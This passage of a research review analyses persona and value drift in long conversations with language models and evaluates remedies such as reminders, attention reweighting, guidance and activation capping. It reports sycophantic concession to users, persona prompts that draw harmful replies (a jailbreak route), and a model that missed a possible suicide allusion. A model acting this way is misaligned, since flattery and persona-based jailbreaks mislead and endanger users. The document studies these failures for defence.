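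The researchers shuffled the questions and repeated the run 50 times for each condition, so the decline can't come from less relevant questions at the end. Both the positive and the negative instruction lost influence, the negative one slightly faster, and the scores drifted towards neutral.

It is unclear whether neutral is the default here. In another experiment with the same scoring, models with no injected value scored close to neutral on questions that had little to do with the value, and further from neutral on relevant ones. If most of the 100 questions had little to do with benevolence, a model with no injected value would also have scored close to neutral, and the drift is a return to the default. Running the same questions with no injected value would settle this.

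It would also explain why the models' own answers did not sustain the value, although replies in character can sustain a persona. A selfish person and a kind one may give the same answer to a question about trying new food, so that answer adds no evidence for either.

### When the model and the user want different things

The influences on a model's values are harder to separate when the user also has strong views. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between a model steered towards one value and a simulated user who pushed towards the same value or its opposite. The two pairs of opposing values were self-direction (deciding for oneself) against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Neither value in a pair is wrong in itself. For instance, one person deciding about a career may need encouragement to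 be independent, while another may need a warning about being able to pay the rent.

Liscio and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the ten Schwartz values from a model's internal activity. After each reply, they subtracted the standardised score for one value of the pair from the score for the other. Call this difference A. They summarised it in two ways:

average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

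net drift = A_T − A₁.

Without steering, Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models all favoured self-direction and universalism. When the steering instruction and the user favoured opposing values, the value closer to this default had the higher average in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side favoured it. When only the user pressed for a value, the models usually followed. User pressure reversed the average between universalism and power, where the default preference was weaker, but not between self-direction and security. This fits the mixing account, under which a stronger default should be harder to reverse.

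The averages hide large changes over the conversation, though. In one condition, a system prompt steered the model towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. Qwen scored 2.10 on its first reply, then between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. If the later scores averaged 0.25, the average effect would be 0.44, and nearly half of it would come from the first reply. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell more slowly, from 1.13 to 0.40, while the 8B model's score held steady.

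The average score can be positive even if the preference reverses partway through a conversation. For example, if the score is 2.1 on the first reply, 0.3 on each of the next four and −0.2 on each of the last five, the average is 0.23. That suggests self-direction was ahead overall, although security was ahead in the last five replies.

Net drift measures the change in expressed values but doesn't identify its cause. More than half of Qwen's net drift of −1.96 in the real example would have happened without the instruction, so the figure overstates how far the instruction collapsed. Net drift was −1.18 when the user pushed for security and the model had no steering, and −0.87 when nobody pushed at all. Every conversation opened with a fixed user message, and Qwen's first reply strongly expressed its own lean in every condition. That reply also raises the average effect, so 39 out of 48 may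 overstate how firmly the default prevails later on.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the clearest reversal. The system prompt and the user, played by Gemma 4 31B, both favoured power, and Llama moved towards power for three or four turns. It then turned back, and by turn 7 it leaned towards universalism. Neither the instruction nor the user's assigned view can explain this, which suggests that Llama was returning to its default. But Gemma's assigned view could have faded too, in which case Llama was partly following Gemma. Measuring the user's values turn by turn would show which model shifted first.

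The probe is moderately accurate. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate labelled texts and didn't check its readings of conversations against human judgment. Since A is a difference, it can't show whether self-direction fell or security rose.

### Values that were wrong from the start

A model can drift from an assigned value only if it expressed that value to begin with. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found that models often don't. They built about 1,200 simulated people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The simulated people each took part in about six conversations, on topics such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers, and carried a summary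 of each conversation into the next.

A judge model rated the values each simulated person expressed in the first two conversations and then over the whole history. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, 19.8 percent of the simulated people had moderate values on both scales at the start.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values at first | Drifted later | Moderate on both scales at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
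| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

Nearly all of the error was present after two conversations, but a study that compared only the assigned values with the final ones would report drift in more than half of the cases. Moderate people were the hardest to simulate. The largest movement was among people with traditional values, from a balanced position on the second scale towards an emphasis on survival.

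This direction is unexpected if the models are returning to their default, because earlier survey studies found that models lean towards Western, educated and liberal views. The debate topics may explain this. A debate about unemployment benefits or fair prices for farmers gives everybody a reason to talk about economic security, so the judge would find survival values in speakers who are moderate on other subjects.

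In a smaller sample of 82, removing the demographic details and keeping only the assigned values raised the share of personas that initially expressed those values to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Gemini. So details such as age, country and religion can make a model less likely to express the values assigned with them. Later drift stayed below 9 percent.

Atif and colleagues probably underestimate drift. The "whole history" includes the first two conversations, about a third of the total, which pulls the final rating towards the initial one. The initial rating also comes after roughly 20 turns of discussion. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, stated positions moved within a few rounds, so some of the "initial" error could be fast drift. A rating before the first conversation would separate fast drift from error that was there at the start. The percentages are also approximate,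 because the judge agreed only moderately with two human annotators.

A low drift figure can also mean that a model conceded immediately. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models argued with a simulated user for five turns. When the user asked directly for an opinion, 51 percent of conversations drifted towards the user's side, often after the model had first said that an AI holds no opinions. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, only 36 percent drifted. The models still ended up siding with the user more often in these conversations, and drift was lower because they had already conceded in the first turn.

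Earlier questions alone seem to shift moral judgments much less. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, tested 19 model configurations on the same questions in one continuous chat and in separate chats. Some answers differed, but no model shifted consistently in one direction.

### When a model hears a good argument

The ship's cook from the earlier example at first says that a host must tell vegetarian guests about the meat stock. The user replies that one guest is recovering from an eating disorder, that the guest's doctor has asked the family not to discuss ingredients at the table, and that the guest agreed to this in advance. The cook then says that the host may keep quiet. This counts as drift, like the changed recipe for the user with a nut allergy, but few people would call it a fault.

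To call such a change a fault, a critic has to establish four things:

1. The answer changed by more than it would if someone asked the question twice.
2. The conversation caused the change.
3. The reasons in the conversation, as they stood at that point, were too weak to justify it.
4. The original view was well enough supported that weak reasons should not have moved it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, defend the standard in the third premise. They hold that we should judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true. Even if the user invented the doctor, the cook still had reason to change its answer.

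The fourth premise fits moral dilemmas poorly. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagreed. If such a question has a right answer, at least one of the two models started with a wrong one and should have changed its answer. GPT-5's 54.7 percent is therefore a good measure of how easily its answers change, but not of how often it was wrong to change them.

Experiments are more useful for testing the second and third premises. A researcher can replace the argument with irrelevant text of the same length. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, did something close to this with 30 controversial questions and lists of one-sentence arguments for one side. The arguments made five models more likely to agree with that side. Arguments taken from a different question had less effect, even when the prompt said that the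 model had already agreed with all of them. The content of the arguments therefore mattered, and a tendency to agree can't explain the whole effect. Longer lists were not clearly more persuasive, but each question had its own list, so this is a poor test of whether evidence accumulates.

**Weak arguments** for the same conclusion test whether the quality of the reasons affects the model's answer. Shapira and colleagues added a false claim to factual questions that models had answered correctly. The models adopted the false claim more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. They followed the user about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would, which suggests that they treated the user's claim as evidence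 more than they tried to please the user. But they gave a user's unsupported claim more weight than the same claim from a neutral third party.

A model that never changes its answer would pass any test that counts every change as drift. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus 5 look much more reliable. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, including cases where the source was right and the model was wrong, Opus 5 changed its answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

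A credible source increased the user's effect by about 0.3 log-odds on Opus 5 and 2.6 on Sonnet 5. If Opus 5 differed only in having a stronger default, the two increases would be about equal. Opus 5 also seems to give less weight to the quality of the evidence, although averages over many questions can distort such a comparison. In the *ContextEcho* coding sessions, however, Opus 5's persona shifted far more than Sonnet 5's, so a single mixing weight per model can't describe both results.

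At least on moral questions, models also move proportionally less toward positions farther from their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 dilemmas, then showed them an argument for another position. The models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when that position was one or two points away, but 7 to 24 percent when it was four or more points away. A linear mixture with a fixed λ would close the same fraction at any distance. The log-odds form fits better because a model that initially gives a distant position very low probability needs more evidence to adopt it.

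Wang and Koch had another model rate every argument for persuasiveness and clarity, in case the distant arguments were simply worse. Controlling for these ratings changed the effect of distance by at most 19 percent. The pattern did not hold for factual questions.

**Reversing the order** of the arguments is the easiest control to run, and it directly measures forgetting. Suppose a user argues one side for five turns and then the other for five, each turn shifts the log-odds by 0.5 toward the side being argued, and the model starts undecided. If nothing fades, the model finishes at 50 percent in either order. If each turn keeps 90 percent of the previous evidence, it finishes at 70 percent in favour of whichever side was argued last. Swapping the order would then move the answer by 40 points, even though the arguments are the same.

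*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that order also affects human moral judgments, and it presents every pair of situations in both orders. People also don't supply a ready-made standard for how much an argument should count. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models agreed only slightly with people about which real arguments should change a view. Some models changed their views too readily and others too rarely.

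*BASIL* (2025) proposes Bayes' rule as the standard instead, and measures how far a user's opinion pushes a model beyond a rational response to the evidence. This works for uncertain facts, because we can say how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. How to apply it to moral claims is much less clear, because we would have to say, for example, how much more likely an argument about honesty would be if lying is wrong.

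*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) added details to accounts of personal conflicts, such as the narrator admitting to a pattern of bad behaviour. The admission is evidence about the narrator, so it may justify a harsher verdict, but its self-critical tone may also sway the model. Giving the same admission in a neutral tone would help separate these two influences.

A model whose moral verdicts don't depend on the order of the options can still be swayed by how a dilemma is told. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model had scored itself. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 percent of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards 6.6 percent. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and it remained about as likely to side with whoever told the story.

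## Interventions that strengthen the default or the instruction

On the log-odds scale, someone who wants to prevent drift can add new evidence, change how strongly the model responds to existing evidence, or move the starting value. Which of these helps depends on the direction of the drift. If a model told to play a ship's cook is reverting to the Assistant, it needs a stronger instruction, and a stronger default would speed up the drift. A stronger default is needed when the Assistant is picking up a user's mysticism.

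### Adding fresh evidence

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of conversations where a model played a shop or airline customer. Average divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6 to 12 percent for the three models they tested. A judge model's average ratings of how well the customer kept to its goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

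In their separate rewriting task, they estimated that drift in Llama-3.1-8B settles at 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives a rise from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes reminders as consistently lowering the level. Neither result is good evidence, because the regression behind them can't distinguish a stable level from noise.

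The divergence measure has another weakness here, because GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the test model and so presumably reads the reminder too. Two models that have just read the same explicit instruction will make more similar predictions whether or not either had drifted. The judge's ratings are more useful, but they don't show how long a reminder's effect lasts. In some runs, divergence dropped after a reminder and then rose again.

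*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest messages for 18 symptoms, which gave a score from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

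The researchers tried a full copy of the persona description, a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt, and a tailored correction. Another model wrote the correction by comparing the latest symptom ratings with those from the first four turns. The researchers inserted the full description and the short reminder either three times per conversation on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved by about 4.3 points. They inserted the tailored correction only when the score had moved by that much.

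| Message | Timing | Change in score per four turns | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −2.39 | | 7.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed | −1.86 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | After drift | −1.74 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description | Fixed | −1.56 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description | After drift | −1.47 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Tailored correction | After drift | −0.32 | 87% | 18.9 |

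The rates leave out the first eight turns, before any message could take effect.

The full description did somewhat better than the short reminder, though the difference was not statistically significant for severe or moderate symptoms taken separately. The mixing account predicts this advantage because a full description puts the persona's traits back into recent text, while a reminder only refers to old text. Waiting for drift before intervening had no clear benefit over a fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of interventions either, since the median conversation then received four full descriptions or five short reminders.

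The software deleted each message after the student's next reply, and its effect seems to have worn off almost at once. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over four-turn stretches that included a full description and fell by 5.2 points over stretches that didn't, though the second figure includes the steep decline at the start. The in-character reply stayed in the conversation but evidently wasn't enough to sustain the persona.

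The earlier numbers for the ship's cook suggest that keeping the reminder in the transcript would help. If an instruction is worth 6 against a default of −4, and each turn keeps 95 percent of the older evidence, the chance of a reply in character is about 50 percent after eight turns. A fresh copy of the instruction raises it to over 99 percent. If the software then deletes the copy, the chance on the next turn is 45 percent. If the copy stays, the chance is still 93 percent eight turns later. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* did not test permanent reminders, but doing so would take few resources.

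The 87 percent figure for the tailored correction probably overstates how well it preserved the character. The model that wrote the corrections was given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so its corrections could target whichever were missing. The judges also saw only the latest four messages. A student who has already described losing some homework has less reason to mention it again, so the score would fall even if the character had not changed.

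*ContextEcho* tests a remedy for models that have drifted from their default during a coding session. The remedy, called an *anchor*, is an exchange of about 78 tokens that software inserts once, after the session. The first user message states that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about its relationship with the user, and a scripted reply accepts this. The second asks for a single-line command with no introduction, and a scripted reply demonstrates the format.

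On Claude Sonnet 5, answers to the personal questions about coding averaged 1.54 out of 3 without the anchor and 2.91 with it. Placebo exchanges of the same shape, about unit conversions, note headings or numbered lists, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. Part of the improvement therefore came from any short, orderly exchange, and a larger part from the anchor's content. Giving the anchor's instructions before the session and again just before the question, with no demonstration, worked at least as well, at 2.99.

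The anchor did more than return models to their defaults. Claude Opus 4.1 had hardly drifted from its usual score of about 0.9, yet the anchor raised its score to 2.77. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally disclaim them when asked what kind of code it finds most beautiful, so this test mainly shows that models follow recent, relevant instructions.

In four Claude models, the anchor scored slightly higher (by 0.15 to 0.43 points) than the same identity statement in the system prompt. This is consistent with more recent text having more influence, although the anchor also included the demonstration.

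The two halves of the anchor had separate effects. With the identity statement alone, the personal answers recovered, but only about 30 percent of replies to a request for a bare command were in the right format. With the demonstration alone, about 95 percent of those replies were in the right format, but the personal answers stayed drifted. This suggests that the two faults did not both come from the loss of a single Assistant persona, because restoring that persona should have repaired both.

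A later test used formats that the anchor never mentions, such as a CSV file with exact columns or a list of words in reverse order. After a coding session, Sonnet 5 met the format requirements 82.1 percent of the time. The anchor raised this to 90.2 percent, and a placebo exchange about unit conversions raised it to 89.4 percent, so the anchor improved formatting no more than the placebo did. Most of the benefit had disappeared 100 messages later.

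The anchor's effect on personal answers lasted over a similar distance, though scores so near the maximum could hide a good deal of fading.

### Giving the instruction more weight

Repeated text takes up room in the context window. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a way to strengthen the system prompt without adding text. Their method, *split-softmax*, works inside every attention head. If the head gives the system prompt a share π of its attention, the method changes this share to

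π′ = π^k,

where k is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the attention on each token of the prompt by π^k/π and the attention on every other token by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π). The total stays at one, and tokens within the prompt keep their relative weights, as do those outside it. At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values favour the prompt more. With k = 0.5, a share of 25 percent becomes 50 percent, and a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent.

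The split-softmax formula sets no minimum on the system prompt's share of attention, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes it as guaranteeing one. If the original share keeps falling, the adjusted share also falls, but more slowly. At k = 0.5, a tenfold drop in the original share becomes roughly a threefold drop in the adjusted share.

*Classifier-free guidance*, an existing method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, changes the prediction instead of the attention. For each token, the model makes one prediction with the system prompt and one without it, reading the same conversation both times. The method combines them as

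log p̂(w) = log p(w | conversation) + α × [log p(w | prompt, conversation) − log p(w | conversation)],

and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. At α = 1 this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. At α = 2 the prompt contributes twice as much to the log-odds. Guidance is therefore close to a literal dial for the instruction's weight in the log-odds form of the mixture. The price is roughly double the computation, because the model has to run twice for every token.

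Li and colleagues compared the two methods with a third, which repeats the system prompt before user messages with a chosen probability. They tested LLaMA2-chat-70B on all 20 ordered pairs of five system prompts. Because a strong intervention can damage other abilities, they also interrupted conversations at the fourth turn with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With every method, settings that made the model follow its prompt more closely also lowered its MMLU score. For a given drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model following its prompt at least as well as the other two methods, averaged over the conversation.

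The averages don't show how the methods' performance changed over the conversation. At settings that lowered MMLU scores by about 0.5, guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on but worse late in the conversation.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the contrast between split-softmax and repetition. Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, each round adds 300 tokens of conversation, and attention spreads evenly over all the text. The prompt's share of attention is then:

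| Rounds | No intervention | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | Extra copy every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 8% | 28% | 29% |
| 8 | 4% | 20% | 27% |

Repeating the prompt eventually outperforms split-softmax because the number of copies grows with the conversation. But by the eighth round, these copies make up more than a quarter of the model's input.

The log-odds account also suggests that guidance fails late in a conversation because it can only multiply the difference that the prompt still makes. Early in the conversation, when the cook's prompt has an influence of 6, setting α to 1.5 raises the chance of a reply in character from 88 percent to over 99 percent. Once that influence has fallen to 1, the same setting raises the chance only from 5 to 8 percent. *DIAL* (2026), whose method builds on guidance, found that text becomes less coherent above α = 2, so a much larger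 α isn't practical.

Another way to raise the instruction's share is to remove other text. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called REA that does this. A small classifier checks each user message for standing rules, such as a 200-word limit on all future answers, and REA places these rules at the front of every later prompt. It then compares each earlier reply with the new question to decide how much of the remaining history to include. It includes closely related exchanges in full. For moderately related ones, it keeps the user's words but replaces the model's reply with a few vectors that summarise it. It leaves out everything else, though an omitted exchange can return when a later question makes it relevant.

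On a benchmark with conversations of more than 60 turns, REA raised Mistral-7B's average score from a judge model from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. It also cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds because the model had less text to process. In two-turn conversations, REA did not improve the score (8.49, compared with 8.54 for the full history), and responses took 12 percent longer.

When Hong and colleagues removed the store of standing rules, the rule-following score fell from 8.18 to 1.95. This drop is little evidence of fading, because without the store, the software includes the message that set a rule only if that part of the conversation resembles the latest question. Hardly any question resembles a rule about starting every answer with the letter O, so the model usually doesn't receive that rule at all. The comparison with the full history is fairer because the model receives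 all the rules, but that score covers the general quality of the answers as well as rule-following.

### Holding the model near its default

Repeating or boosting a system prompt does nothing for a model that has no assigned persona and is drifting away from the Assistant. For this case, Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which uses the direction they had found to separate the default Assistant from other characters. At each token and in several layers, it changes the model's internal activity h to

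h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, τ is a threshold, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, or how far the activity extends along the axis.

Suppose v has length one and the threshold is 5. If the projection is 2, the difference is 2 − 5 = −3, so the formula subtracts −3v, which is the same as adding 3v, and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is +2, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, activation capping sets a lower limit on how Assistant-like the activity can be. It leaves every other direction at that layer unchanged.

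Lu and colleagues tested many combinations of thresholds and layers and found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, in the middle to late part of each network. They set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-play and default answers. They report that this is close to the default Assistant's average projection, so the floor probably also raises the projections of many ordinary replies slightly.

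With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. The models kept their scores on four benchmarks:

- IFEval, for following instructions
- MMLU Pro, for general knowledge
- GSM8k, for mathematics
- EQ-Bench, for emotional intelligence, which the researchers included because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills

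Some settings even raised the scores slightly. But the researchers chose the best settings by comparing results on these same tests, which makes those settings look somewhat better than they are.

The reduction of nearly 60 percent is relative. Before capping, these persona prompts drew harmful replies in 65 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, so a 60 percent cut would leave roughly 26 to 35 percent. Without a persona, the same questions drew harmful replies in at most 4.5 percent of cases, so capping weakens this kind of attack but does not restore the model's normal behaviour.

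The test also uses a single prompt, not a long conversation. For drift, the evidence is a set of individual conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping. In one, Qwen had promised an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With capping, it still offered comfort but encouraged the user to connect with other people. The replays reuse the original user messages, which were written in reply to the uncapped model, so a user who received the calmer replies might have said something different.

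A floor and a constant push have different effects as a conversation gets longer. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds that the model leaves the Assistant persona start at −4 and rise by 0.3 with every turn. A constant push lowers them by 2 throughout. A floor under the Assistant persona instead works as a ceiling on these log-odds, here at −2. The chance that the model has left the persona is then:

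| Turn | No intervention | Constant push | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | under 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 27% | 5% | 12% |
| 20 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 40 | over 99% | over 99% | 12% |

The push delays the change by about seven turns, but it also affects replies at the start, when nothing is wrong. The floor has no effect early on, then holds for the rest of the conversation.

This advantage depends on the log-odds following the model's position on one axis, which is at best partly true. A floor treats a demon persona and an angel persona the same way if they have the same position on that axis. In the steering experiment in *ContextEcho*, restoring the position didn't restore the judged answers, but that experiment used a constant push, so a floor might do better.

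### Training

Ordinary post-training already strengthens the system prompt somewhat. Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B before and after training on human feedback, and found that the trained version gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, though that share still declined over the conversation.

*DIAL* uses training to get the effect of guidance without running the whole model twice. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers train a small add-on network to imitate guidance at strengths between 0.5 and 2, so that a user can choose how strictly the model should follow an instruction such as "Keep it short". The add-on has 20.6 million parameters for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. It edits the internal activity at one layer, beginning with

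h + max(τ − ⟨u, h⟩, 0) × u.

This is the activation capping formula written another way, except that the add-on picks a new direction u and a new threshold τ for every token, based on the instruction, the recent activity and the chosen strength. It then adjusts the length of the resulting vector. With the add-on, text generation runs at 96 to 99 percent of its normal speed.

The design could also protect an instruction from dilution. At each token, the add-on reads only the instruction and the 16 most recent edited states, so the amount of material competing with the instruction in the add-on doesn't grow with the conversation. But the activity the add-on has to correct still depends on everything the model has read. An add-on trained only on single requests might make the wrong corrections in a long chat, so training examples for chatbots should include earlier turns.

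Developers can also reward a model directly for staying in character over a whole conversation. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai et al., 2025) used measures of persona consistency as the reward, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. This training requires access to the model's weights and substantial computing power, which many research groups lack.

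It's unclear which part of the mixture such training changes. It could increase the weight of the assigned persona, weaken the competing Assistant default, or make the model stick more closely to its own earlier statements. Any of these changes would reduce contradictions. Replacing the persona halfway through a conversation is one way to tell them apart. A model that gives more weight to instructions should switch quickly, while a model that mostly follows its earlier statements should keep playing the old character.

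### Which results test the fourth premise

The fourth premise of the mixing account is that changing the mixing weights changes drift in predictable ways. Most of the results for reminders and anchors don't test this premise, because a model that just followed the latest instruction would also respond to those reminders and anchors, even if it didn't weigh a default against accumulated evidence.

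Split-softmax is a better test because it adds no text. The model followed its prompt more closely as Li and colleagues increased the strength of the intervention, which a rule of obeying the latest instruction can't explain. Xiang's experiments with attention in small models support the same conclusion, and Bigelow and colleagues predicted the effect of steering strengths they had left out of their fit. These results make it likely that the influence of a prompt or a default can be adjusted by degrees. The evidence from Li and colleagues is narrow, though, because it covers only five system prompts and one model from 2023. The arithmetic for early and late rounds also explains a pattern they had already observed, which is easier than predicting a new one.

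Guidance stopped working in later rounds, which suggests that extra weight on the instruction does not always reduce drift by the same amount. The log-odds form can account for this if the prompt's contribution has shrunk by then, but nobody has measured that contribution turn by turn in these conversations.

In a stricter test, researchers would estimate the default, the strength of the instruction and the rate of forgetting from conversations without any intervention, then predict the size of each remedy's effect before testing it. With the cook's numbers from before, the chance of a reply in character at turn 20 should be 14 percent with no intervention, 32 percent with guidance at α = 1.5, and 85 percent with a second copy of the prompt added at turn 10 and left in place. An unrelated message of the same length at turn 10 should leave the chance near 14 percent. The placebo results in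 *ContextEcho* show that this last condition is necessary, since an irrelevant exchange can have an effect.

### When the default or the instruction is too strong

An instruction with too much weight can override requests from people who have good reason to change it. Suppose a user tells the ship's cook, "I'm still learning English and can't follow your clipped sentences." If this message contributes −5 in log-odds and the cook's other numbers stay the same, the chance of another gruff reply is 5 percent. Guidance at α = 2 doubles the prompt's contribution from 6 to 12, which raises the chance to 95 percent. The user's message is still in the context, but the doubled prompt outweighs it.

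REA could ignore corrections for a different reason. Its published update rule adds each new standing instruction to the store and never removes one. If a user sets a 200-word limit and later lifts it, the old limit stays at the front of every prompt. For the correction to work, the classifier has to recognise the later message as an instruction, and the model then has to follow it over the old limit.

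A floor under the Assistant persona works against every character far from the Assistant, including harmless ones. If a game studio wanted its model to play a ghost, capping might make the character fade, as a long conversation does. In the replayed case of the inside-information broker, capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That is a good outcome for a criminal character, but it doesn't show how well a capped model would play a ghost. None of the four benchmarks measures role-play, so the finding that capping preserves abilities doesn't extend to it.

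Strengthening the system prompt carries the opposite risk, because the system prompt may be harmful. In the long dialogues studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models refused more harmful requests as their assigned personas faded. A method that kept those personas at full strength would presumably have kept the refusal rate lower.

Deleting the conversation to get rid of drift can also remove information the model needs. *ContextEcho* measured the value of this information by stopping a coding session at 25 points and asking three models for the next tool call, such as a command to run. The models had read either the recent part of the real session or an equally long extract from an unrelated one. When they had read the real session, the details of their calls matched the original calls more closely, by 0.15 to 0.22 points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.32 where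 the session continued with the same kind of task and 0.02 where the task changed.

These figures exclude points at which a model produced no usable call. If those points count as zero, the advantage is still positive for all three models but statistically clear for only one. Results from Hong and colleagues suggest that discarding old text can lower performance. When they kept only the five most recent exchanges, the score in long conversations fell from 6.32 to 5.03. Reminders and anchors avoid this loss because they leave the earlier text in place.
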